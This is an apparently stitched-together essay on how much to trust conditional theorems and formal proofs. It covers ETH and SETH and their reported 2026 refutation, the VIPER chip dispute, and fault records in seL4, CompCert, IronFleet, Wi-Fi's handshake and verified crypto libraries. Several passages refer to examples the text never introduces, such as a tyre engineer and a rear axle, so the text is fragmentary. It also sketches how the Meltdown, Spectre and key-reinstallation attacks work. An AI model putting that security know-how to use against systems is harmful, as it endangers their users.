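In "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity" (2018), Ryan Williams gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80%, ETH 70% and SETH 25%, according to the table reproduced in Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The order is consistent, since SETH implies ETH, ETH implies P ≠ NP, and a hypothesis can't be more probable than something it implies. By these estimates, SETH would have only about a 36% chance of being true even assuming ETH was true.

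Writing on Computational Complexity (2018), Fortnow said the 20% chance Williams left for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". They had much the same evidence but weighed it differently. Emanuele Viola had pointed out that researchers had proved fewer significant lower bounds, which show that a problem is hard, than upper bounds, which come from finding better algorithms. Fortnow thought Williams's estimate rested on similar logic. He answered that an upper bound needs only one algorithm, while a lower bound has to rule out infinitely many.

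The case for ETH was thin, at least as Gasarch, who believed it, described it. He had drafted a list of his reasons about two years before the refutation and published it afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find a much faster algorithm, and he thought there wasn't one. He had a further reason to believe P ≠ NP, which was that a fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would give fast algorithms for all of them. He wished he had a similar reason to believe ETH.

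### The refutation, and what became of the lower bound

OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k in about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. Since log log n / √log n shrinks to zero as n grows, the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0, which refutes ETH and therefore SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model. Both companies checked their results in the proof checker Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

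The fraction shrinks very slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant hidden in the O, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store. Szeider also compared the Lean statement with the theorem it was meant to express and found the statement correct, though for a somewhat weaker bound.

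None of this affects Backurs and Indyk's deduction. A truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would still give a 2^(0.95N) algorithm for k-SAT. Before October 2026 such a k-SAT algorithm would have been a breakthrough, but now a faster one exists, at least for unimaginably large formulas. The refutation undermines the lower bound but doesn't supply a counterexample. As Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their implications false. Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that this is because the reductions go only one way. A fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors yields one for k-SAT, but nobody knows how to turn the new k-SAT algorithms into a fast one for Orthogonal Vectors.

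*Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026) reports no truly subquadratic algorithm so far for computing edit distance exactly. It bases the lower bound on the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which holds that comparing every pair of vectors from two lists is essentially the fastest way to find an orthogonal pair. SETH implies this hypothesis, so the hypothesis is a safer premise than SETH, though it is still open. An argument that started from it in 2019 would have kept its premise in October 2026 but lost a reason for believing it.

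Researchers have since looked for other support. Zhou reaches the same conclusion, for deterministic algorithms, from a different premise, that no such algorithm saves a fixed fraction of the exponent on a special family of formulas whose clauses lengthen as the number of variables grows. OpenAI's guarantee covers only fixed clause lengths, so it doesn't refute this premise. But hardly anyone has had time to attack it, whereas SETH had survived more than twenty years of attempts at refutation. Chukhin proves a weaker result without an unproven premise, showing that exhaustive search for orthogonal vectors is nearly optimal among circuits with a fixed number of layers, if the vectors are long enough. Ordinary programs aren't limited in that way, so the theorem gives no lower bound for them.

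The specification also mattered. On 6 October 2026, as Gorbachev notes, OpenAI announced an algorithm that approximates edit distance to within any chosen percentage in nearly linear time, provided that all edits have equal weight. Backurs and Indyk's theorem concerned exact distances, so it never ruled this out. Even if SETH had been true, a biologist who needed the distance only to within 1% would have been misled by reading that nobody could compute it much faster.

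How far confidence in the exact lower bound should fall depends on how much of it came from SETH. Suppose that someone thinks the bound has a 60% chance of being true even if SETH is false, because so many people have failed to find a faster method. With Williams's 25% for SETH, the formula of total probability gives

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70.

Putting 95% on SETH gives 0.98. When SETH falls, both people should end up at 0.60, so the believer drops 38 points and the doubter 10. This assumes that how SETH was refuted did not affect the 60%. The refutation probably lowered that figure, since new kinds of algorithm had just beaten several other old barriers.

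### Pooling opinions

A reader in 2019 who was deciding how confident to be in SETH could see that experts disagreed but couldn't settle the matter by studying the mathematics. Philosophers have mostly examined a simpler case, in which two people who are equally well informed and equally competent on a question (epistemic peers) find that they disagree about it.

Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the equal weight view, on which two equally reliable people who disagree should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. In Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records divide a restaurant bill in their heads. If one gets $43 a share and the other $45, neither should stay confident in their answer until they have checked. A natural way to extend this to probabilities is to average them. If three specialists give SETH credences of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4, the average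 is 1.95/3 = 0.65.

If the three had started from even odds and then each collected separate evidence, the correct method would be to multiply their odds instead of averaging their probabilities. Their odds are 19 to 1, 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. The last two cancel out, leaving 19 to 1, or 0.95. So the same three opinions can justify either 0.65, which is their average, or 0.95, depending on how the three reached them.

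If three colleagues of the first specialist also say 0.95 because they have all heard the same argument, the average rises to 0.80 and the multiplied odds to about 130,000 to 1. But the colleagues add hardly more evidence than the second tyre engineer who had only read the first engineer's report. They add a little because several people have now looked for mistakes in the argument.

Belief in these hypotheses rested largely on shared grounds. In *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Vyas and Williams (2020) observe that every known approach to k-SAT (backtracking, local search and the polynomial method) had run into the same kind of limit. This even led people to propose a hypothesis stronger than SETH. If a hundred specialists believed SETH because no known method could beat that limit, their agreement mostly reflected one fact about three families of methods.

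The hypotheses weren't independent. Earlier in October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two other standard assumptions, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest paths in networks. Someone who gave these two and ETH a 90% chance each of being true, and treated them as independent, would have put the chance of all three being false at one in a thousand. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) then refuted a fourth, by a method closely related to Anthropic's refutation of ETH. Researchers had also used the Hyperclique Hypothesis to argue that some versions of Orthogonal Vectors are hard, so a second, seemingly separate argument for their hardness failed along with the first.

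Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view lets opinions displace the evidence they are about. Two peers who had both misread the evidence could become reasonable just by averaging their credences. On his total evidence view, the right credence depends on both the original evidence and other people's judgments of it. A specialist who could see how few methods people had tried might then have been right to stay below the average. But an outsider can't assess that evidence directly, so Kelly's advice to the outsider is close to Elga's. His view does add a reason to ask experts for their grounds as well as their credences, and a careful reader could have learned a good deal from Gasarch's list.

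Richard Feldman's evidentialism ties justification to the evidence a person has at the time. He holds that a body of evidence supports only one attitude towards a claim, and that peers who have shared all their evidence and still disagree should suspend judgement. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, resists such agnosticism about unproved conjectures because too much scepticism can harm science. Suspending judgement is also too blunt here, because it would treat ETH and SETH alike when Williams had good reason to rate one well above the other.

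Defenders of steadfast views hold that a person may sometimes keep an opinion when a peer disagrees. Fortnow kept his about P ≠ NP, which remains open, and gave his reasons. That may be a sensible policy for a specialist, and a field probably benefits if some of its members hold on to unpopular views. But it doesn't help a reader who has not formed an opinion.

### Weakest links

The argument about edit distance had only one disputed premise, SETH. When several premises are doubtful, confidence in the conclusion depends on how the doubts combine. John Pollock, whose work underlies the classification of defeaters, held that the conclusion of a deductive argument is as justified as its least justified premise. He rejected the probabilistic view that small doubts accumulate, partly because it would leave the conclusions of long arguments with hardly any justification even when their premises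 were well supported.

If a theorem assumes three hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.9, Pollock's weakest-link rule gives the conclusion 0.9 too. Adams's bound guarantees only 0.7. If the hypotheses are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.729. Pollock didn't regard degrees of justification as probabilities, but if one reads them that way, his 0.9 is the highest possible probability that all three hypotheses are true. It is reached only if the hypotheses are either all true or all false. The events of October 2026 suggest that hypotheses in this field are closer to that case than independence would imply.

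Pollock's rule is hard to accept for a braking system. Suppose that, after the tyre engineer's objection, a second expert cut credence in the vehicle's sensors from 0.99 to 0.71. Pollock's rule would still give 0.70, because credence in the brakes would still be the lowest. Adams's bound would drop from 0.67 to 0.39. An operator would be wrong to ignore the second objection because the first was slightly worse.

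### What a reader in 2019 should have believed

The reader should have been nearly certain of the conditional theorem but undecided about SETH, with a credence of perhaps a half or less, because a leading specialist had published an estimate of 25%. The lower bound on edit distance deserved more confidence than SETH, because it could hold even if SETH were false and because decades of work on the problem had produced no truly subquadratic algorithm.

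Whether that was good enough depended on what the reader wanted to do. A 70% chance that no n^1.9 algorithm exists would have discouraged a programmer from spending a year looking for one, and so would a 98% chance. But for someone whose product would fail if such an algorithm turned up, the difference was between a 30% risk and a 2% risk. The theorem also had a use that didn't depend on whether SETH was true. Fischer describes such hypotheses as marking the frontier of what people know how to do, so that anyone who wants a faster algorithm for a problem whose lower bound depends on one should first try to refute it. Backurs and Indyk had shown that a truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would yield a faster k-SAT algorithm than any then known.

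The refutation of ETH is only weak evidence that Williams reasoned better than those who believed it. He gave ETH a 30% chance of being false, while a colleague who was 95% sure of it gave 5%, so the refutation favours his estimate by 6 to 1. His low confidence in SETH earns him no further credit, because SETH must be false if ETH is. By the same measure, the refutation favours someone who declared ETH certainly false on a whim over Williams by more than 3 to 1.

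Feldman's evidentialism seems right that the quality of a judgement made in 2018 depends on the evidence available in 2018. If Fortnow described it correctly, Williams's reasoning relied on the scarcity of lower bounds compared with new algorithms. That was a fair consideration, and Fortnow had a fair reply, that one would expect lower bounds to be scarcer even if the problems were hard. The refutation didn't make either argument better, but it is a reason to take the possibility of surprising algorithms more seriously when specialists next disagree about a hypothesis of this kind.

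## The VIPER microprocessor: a dispute over the word "proved"

Unlike Backurs and Indyk, who had a complete proof and put its premise in their paper's title, the designers of VIPER, a British microprocessor of the 1980s, had an incomplete chain of proofs. The chip's sellers nevertheless described it as proved. Specialists disputed that description, and a company that had licensed the technology took the matter to the High Court.

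VIPER stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, for equipment such as aircraft controls and nuclear power stations. The design is simple, and the processor halts if it meets an illegal instruction, an unexpected arithmetic overflow or a memory that doesn't respond in time. Official interest in proof was growing. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that in 1986 a Cabinet Office advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be compulsory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths.

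### Four descriptions of one chip

The team described VIPER at four levels. The top level specifies how the memory and the visible registers change when the chip executes an instruction. Below it, the major-state machine divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching the instruction and reading from memory. The block model describes the main components, including the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), which does the additions and comparisons. The lowest level is the circuit of logic gates. If each lower level correctly implements the one above it, the circuit behaves as the top level specifies.

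Cullyer linked the top two levels with a pencil-and-paper proof that took him three weeks. RSRE then hired the University of Cambridge to check the work by machine, and Avra Cohn redid the proof in the theorem prover HOL, which took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review for NASA, reports that she found the major-state machine tested for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. Cullyer's proof was therefore wrong. Cohn corrected the descriptions and then finished her own proof.

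Even so, Cohn warns in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that this proof "does not actually ensure very much". Both levels represent the ALU by the same expression, so the proof never has to evaluate it, and the theorem would have held even if the ALU computed every sum incorrectly.

She next tried to connect the top level directly to the block model. Part of the block model existed only as a diagram, which she had to turn into logic partly by guesswork. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible-looking results from the faulty version, and noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection. She eventually proved what the block model does for every type of instruction, assuming nobody resets the chip partway through and the memory responds in time. According to MacKenzie, this partial proof had more than seven million steps.

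Cohn didn't prove that the block model's results match the top level. For an addition, the top level extends both numbers to 33 bits, adds them and cuts the 34-bit result down to 32 bits. The block model adds the 32-bit numbers as they are and cuts the 33-bit result down to 32. The two must agree, because the extension affects only bits that the chip then discards, but a proof in HOL would need theorems about strings of bits that nobody had yet developed. For some other operations, Cohn couldn't tell by inspection whether the results were right. She stopped in 1988 and gave the results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

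RSRE connected the block model to the gates by a kind of simulation it called "intelligent exhaustion". An AND gate gives a low output whenever one input is low, so a single test with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. Enough tests of this kind can cover every possible input. RSRE ran more than 6,000 of them, but Brock and Hunt found no proof that these covered every case. The method also scales badly for addition, because checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2^(n+2) tests, or about 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore tested the ALU as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the slices would work together.

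The simulations used ELLA, a hardware description language with no formal connection to the logic Cohn used, so people translated between the two by hand. *VIPER project*, a summary in NASA's archive, attributes most of the project's problems to interfaces of this kind.

Although intelligent exhaustion fell short of proof, it found errors in the early circuit designs that Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. Cohn's proofs found errors in descriptions of the circuit rather than in the circuit itself. In August 1989 RSRE checked a later version of the chip with a better tool and confirmed everything except some comparators, which had too many inputs to analyse.

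### What a finished proof would have left out

The top level covers only the ordinary execution of instructions. It does not describe what happens when an operator resets the chip or a memory fails to respond, so no proof based on it could show that VIPER handles either event correctly. The chip's responses to these events were among its safety features. RSRE knew about the gap, but its method lacked the notion of time needed to describe a memory time-out.

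The specification of arithmetic was also incomplete. According to RSRE's informal description, VIPER stops when an addition or subtraction overflows, which refers to signed numbers, but the formal specification contains none. Brock and Hunt point out that someone who wrote a program to add two integers a and b couldn't use the specification to prove that the answer is a + b, because it doesn't connect the chip's 32-bit words with integers or define which sums are too big to fit.

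Cohn also questioned how closely the models corresponded to the chips. Manufacturers were already making VIPER when she started, apparently from different design documents, and the errors she found in the models didn't appear in the chips. That was fortunate, but it also weakens the case for the proofs, because if mistakes in a model don't reach the chip, a correct model is only weak evidence that the chip is correct. She guessed, while saying this wasn't an expert opinion, that abstract correctness of this sort contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems.

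### From the brochure to the High Court

At the end of 1986, the RSRE team wrote in a paper that it had used formal methods to prove that the gates conform to the top-level specification. MacKenzie notes that the team made clear in the same paper that part of the proof was still under construction. Later claims soon omitted that qualification. Promotional material from December 1987 offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and in 1988 a consultant wrote in a VIPER newsletter that the proof extended to the gate-level design. Cohn thought the consultant's claim could be called false, depending on what "proven" meant, because as far as she knew nobody had formally proved anything at or near that level.

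In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER in critical military equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988). By then Charter Technologies, a small firm in Worcester, had bought a licence to sell software tools for the chip. Cohn's detailed report on the block model reached RSRE in May 1988, but Charter said it saw none of her findings until mid-1989. In July 1990 Teknis, an Australian firm building an A$12 million railway signalling and crossing system around VIPER, threatened to sue. These details come from a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley forwarded to other HOL users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (1990). The article dates Charter's licence to January 1988, but *The Independent* later gave 1987, which fits the date of the brochure better.

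Charter issued a writ in January 1991, alleging that the Ministry had negligently misrepresented the chip's capabilities and potential market. The Ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. According to the *Independent* report, reprinted in the online forum RISKS Digest (1991), Charter stopped trading on 2 May, dropped the action and arranged to go into voluntary liquidation on 4 June. Its managing director blamed the company's losses on VIPER and the Ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. Because Charter dropped the case, no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof, though MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to.

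In May 1991 the defence minister Kenneth Carlisle told Parliament that theoreticians were debating whether VIPER was "proved", but that nobody had found an error in the design and the Ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system (Hansard 1991). MacKenzie also reports that nobody had found a bug. But VIPER had few users who might have found one. Marconi, which was making prototypes, had no commercial orders in mid-1990, and MacKenzie counts only two adopters of VIPER, a defence project and the Australian railway system. Later verified systems have been used enough to show where their faults lie.

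### Whether a proof needs readers

The dispute drew on an argument that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made in 1979. They said that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Nobody does this with the formal verification of a program, because it is too long and tedious to read. In their view, people can therefore only believe it blindly or not at all.

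MacKenzie collects some of the replies. One critic answered that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election can't decide which. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages, but he too found long formal proofs unconvincing and wanted short ones that people could understand. By contrast, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, argued that a person checking a long calculation by hand is more likely to make a mistake than a machine is. Cohn reported a proposal for a common proof format, so that a program at one site could check proofs produced at another.

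The VIPER case gives some support to both sides. Cullyer wrote his proof for people to read, and the attempt to mechanise it exposed the error. But HOL could not detect that Cohn had swapped two lines, just as KeYmaera X could not detect that x marks the rear axle, and a person had to notice. De Millo and his colleagues therefore seem to have been right that verification needs readers, but only to check what the theorem states. Independent checkers can check the derivation, as *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* argues.

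After the legal action ended, Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended VIPER on similar grounds. He argued that if only fully formal derivations count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproved, and that the looser standard is good enough for engineers. But under the Ministry's own standard for safety-critical software, issued in April 1991, a rigorous argument was no substitute for a formal proof. MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, suggests that formal proof draws its authority from logic, and rigorous argument from mathematics.

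VIPER's problem was more basic than this. Working out one side of an equation without comparing it with the other isn't an informal proof either. Readers had also examined the argument, as Thomas's standard requires, and found it incomplete. Brock and Hunt concluded that RSRE had simulated the chip extensively and checked it informally, but had not formally verified it. Their employer was developing a verified processor of its own, which might be a reason to discount their conclusion, but their objections were specific enough to check, and Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft.

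In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof is about abstract objects, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical machine behaves. No further work on VIPER could have answered this objection. He was disputing the computer scientist Tony Hoare's 1969 view that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to complain that Fetzer had misunderstood program verification. VIPER's designers accepted his point about hardware. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, Kershaw agrees that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device. Partly for this reason, RSRE had arranged for two manufacturers to make the chip by different processes.

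Fetzer's objection applies to every chip, so it is no reason to trust VIPER less than its competitors. When *Computer Weekly* asked about the criticisms, the Ministry replied that nothing is absolutely fail-safe. That reply concedes Fetzer's objection and explains why there was no proof about the silicon, but it does not answer Cohn's point that there was none about the gates.

### The chip and the advertisement

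The incomplete proof removes a reason for confidence in the chip but gives no reason to suspect a fault. Each unproved link adds a premise to the detached claim that VIPER executes its instructions correctly. Suppose an engineer gives a credence of 0.98 to the link between the top level and the block model, 0.98 to the link between the block model and the gates, and 0.99 to the silicon matching the gates. By Adams's bound, their credence in the whole claim should then be at least 0.95. Finished proofs of the first two links would have raised that minimum to about 0.99. On these figures, a buyer who had believed the advertisement should have lowered the minimum by about four points after reading Cohn, while one who had never counted on a proof had nothing to revise. For the first buyer, the maximum chance of a design fault rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%, which may not matter for a laboratory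 instrument but does for a reactor shutdown system.

The gaps in the specification affect some uses of the chip much more than others, and finishing the proof would not have closed them. None of the formal work shows that VIPER halts when its memory stops responding. If a railway crossing's safety depends on that halt, its builder should be only as confident in the halt as tests of it allow. Someone who needs only the ordinary instructions, and has other protection against memory faults, can mostly ignore the omission.

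The exaggerated advertising is not evidence about the circuit. The sellers had a reason to write "proved" whether or not the chain of proof was complete, so the word should have had little effect on a careful buyer's confidence. Their overstatement is a good reason to check their other claims about VIPER, including the size of its market. According to *The Independent*, Charter complained that it had wasted money, staff and time on a design that nobody had proved, not that a chip had failed.

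## The seL4 kernel and other verified software: where faults were found

VIPER had so few users that its clean record was weak evidence of its correctness. The seL4 microkernel has been in use for over a decade, and its developers publish their assumptions and what has gone wrong. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the processor and memory and keeps other programs apart. On a drone, for example, it can stop a fault in the camera software from reaching the flight controls.

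### What the seL4 proofs cover

The central theorem is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification prescribes. The seL4 team finished proving it in 2009. Further security theorems show that, in a system with this specification, a program can't change data without authorisation (integrity), block other programs' use of resources (availability) or learn their information (confidentiality). Another proof shows that the compiled machine code does what the C code does, so users need not trust the compiler. The team has also verified a tool that sets up a system to match a written description of which component may access what. Not every version of the kernel has all these proofs.

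The security theorems have conditions that users must meet. Integrity fails if someone gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between security domains that the kernel schedules separately, not between every pair of threads.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining premises:

- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines in the Arm version, is correct.
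- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffer correctly, so that they don't affect its behaviour.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a consistent starting state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak.

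The developers write of the last premise, "We know this not to be the case", because the model omits timing. They also admit that their argument about how the kernel's own memory accesses behave depends on a list of conditions that they compiled by hand and that might be incomplete. They think one of the listed premises is much more likely to be wrong than the logic or the proof checker.

The seL4 team reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. The team has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in its assumptions about hardware and compilers. But a defect in verified code here means a departure from the specification, so the count of zero excludes cases where the specification itself was not what users wanted. The team tests the verified code partly to look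 for such cases.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws in widely used processors. To save time, these processors start executing later instructions before they know whether they should, and discard the results if not. Discarding the results restores the registers and memory but not the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data.

In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a byte of the kernel's memory. The processor blocks the read, but only after using the byte to choose which of 256 locations to load into the cache. The program then times its access to each location, and the fastest one reveals the byte. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes the processor to make wrong predictions while running another program, so that the other program leaks its own secrets in a similar way.

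Neither flaw contradicted a seL4 theorem. The registers and memory still held the values that the model predicts, and the team had excluded fine-grained timing when it published the confidentiality proof in 2013. That proof covered a version for Arm processors, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's. But the claim that programs on seL4 can't read each other's secrets, stated without the proof's assumptions, was false on vulnerable chips. *Crisis* (2018), a post by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, attributed the flaws to a choice between security and performance that people had been avoiding. The developers added a defence for Intel-type processors as soon as they learned of Meltdown.

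Specialists already knew that the premise about leaks was false, so Meltdown couldn't lower an informed person's credence in it. Meltdown instead changed the other quantity in Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance of harm when the premise fails. A company that shared a machine with its competitors had good reason to raise its estimate of that chance. The drone's builder had much less reason to do so, because it mainly needed to stop the camera software from overwriting the flight controls. The flaws let attackers read memory but not write to it, and the integrity theorem doesn't use the premise about leaks.

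The seL4 team has since tried to make the premise true through time protection. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) explains that the kernel divides the larger caches between security domains, and that when it switches domains it clears the state on the processor core and waits until a fixed time has passed. *Time Protection* (2018) reports that this removed timing channels with low overhead, within the limits of the hardware. Sison (2026) notes that some channels were impossible to close because the x86 and Arm chips that the team tested had no instructions for clearing some of the state. Trustworthy Systems concludes that complete protection needs a new agreement between hardware and software designers about what a processor guarantees.

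### Three distributed systems

Deciding which premise to check first requires evidence of which premises have failed. Fetzer's argument that no proof covers a physical machine gives little help with this. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several computers and must keep their copies of the data consistent when messages arrive late or machines crash.

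The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with a testing tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted disk writes. They also checked each system for faults found in the others or in unverified systems. They found 16 faults. Most were in the interface code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, and the rest were in the specifications and verification tools.

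| System | Specification | Tools | Interface code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the 11 interface faults made servers crash or hang. Verdi's server, for instance, needed one call to the operating system to deliver a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar's proofs depended on a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. These faults are undermining defeaters because the theorems were correct but their premises about the software's surroundings were false.

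The worst tool fault came from a packaging mistake. IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. The program managing the verification read a message reporting no errors and stopped before reaching the message about the crash. It therefore reported any program as verified, even one that contained a false assertion. By the formula for unreliable instruments, a favourable report from that installation should not have raised anyone's confidence. The researchers found no critical fault in the core components that reason about proofs.

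IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and hadn't understood the intended property to include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The two sides disagreed about whether to call this a fault, but they agreed that the theorem didn't guarantee exactly-once execution, which is what a bank would need to know before using the library to record payments.

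After more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues had found no fault in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, which are hard to get right. Four unverified systems in real use had 12 reported protocol faults in one year. The researchers decline to compare total numbers of faults, because the unverified systems were larger, had many more users and were examined differently. Of the 555 reported faults sampled from the unverified systems, only about 2% were in protocols, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. A verified protocol would therefore have prevented some difficult faults but left most of the reported ones.

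### Testing a verified compiler

Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that looked for faults in a verified implementation. In that study, published in 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues described Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported 325 faults in 11 compilers, with at least one in each.

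One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves like the source program. Yang and colleagues gave it a function that computes whether −1 ≤ (1 && x). Since (1 && x) is always 0 or 1, the function should always return 1 (true), but CompCert's code returned 0 because it compared the numbers as if neither could be negative. This fault and five like it were in the front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. Two more faults arose because the model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. These two did no harm because the assembler, which runs next, rejected the faulty instructions.

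CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover part of the front end, partly because of these reports. By early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the development version. It found faults in the middle stages of all the other compilers, where they rearrange code to make it faster, but none in CompCert's. Csmith concentrates on those stages and is poor at finding departures from the C language standard, so this is strong evidence about CompCert's optimisations but weaker evidence about the rest of the compiler.

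### The Wi-Fi handshake

Both studies found faults in code or in models of machines, but a proof about a protocol can also leave out a step that matters. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof about Wi-Fi's four-way handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh encryption key. They proved that the key stays secret and that each side is really talking to the other. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could often decrypt the traffic anyway.

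The device starts using the key when it receives the third message, and it replies with the fourth. If the fourth doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third again. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the device install the same key twice, and each installation resets a counter that numbers the packets. The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits, s, that hides a packet's contents, p, by exclusive-or (written ⊕). If two packets use the same key and counter, anyone can combine their encrypted forms:

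(p₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ s) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The stream cancels out, so an attacker who knows or can guess one packet can read the other.

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack left the proved properties intact, because the attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate either side in a handshake. The model didn't represent the installation of the key, so the proof didn't cover installing it twice. A cautious buyer who searched for expert objections to the proof in 2016 would probably not have found this one. A lack of disagreement is weak evidence that a model is complete, because experts who share a model may all overlook the same omission.

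### More recent records

Cryptographic libraries provide a longer record of verified code in wide use. Firefox and Linux use code from HACL*, a library verified in the F* language. Bhargavan, who helped develop it, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that a compiler turns its 245,000 lines of verified source into 135,000 lines of deployable code, and adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers twice found that a specification was wrong and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found faults in the unverified C, though it is only about 1% of the size of the rest.

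Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company, Cryspen. The consultancy Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries a week earlier, and it replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses another name for Cryspen. By June, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), written at the same consultancy, had counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in a decompression formula.

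The two firms were quarrelling openly, and each had a reputation to protect, but readers need not decide which to trust because anyone can compare a constant with the published standard. The firms also seem to have meant different things by "verified code", much as VIPER's sellers and critics meant different things by "proved". A mistake in a specification doesn't show that the running program is wrong, but it does mean that the proof no longer supports the claim that the program is right. Kobeissi (2026) adds in *Verification Facade* that the tool used for libcrux translates programs into F* before anyone proves anything about them, and that the translation can differ from the original in ways that matter for security.

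In 2026, a researcher tested lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, reports that a Claude agent ran the library about 106 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in its verified code. The agent did find a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and a 156-byte file that crashed an unverified part of the library. Lean itself partly explains the lack of memory faults in the verified code, because the language prevents many of them even in programs without proofs.

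One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged both times would also satisfy this theorem. The library has other theorems about the compression format, but someone has to notice that they are needed.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs like seL4's took years of expert work, so few programs had them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would reduce that work enough to make verification practical for ordinary software. He argued that it wouldn't matter if a language model wrote nonsense, because the proof checker would reject it and the model would have to try again.

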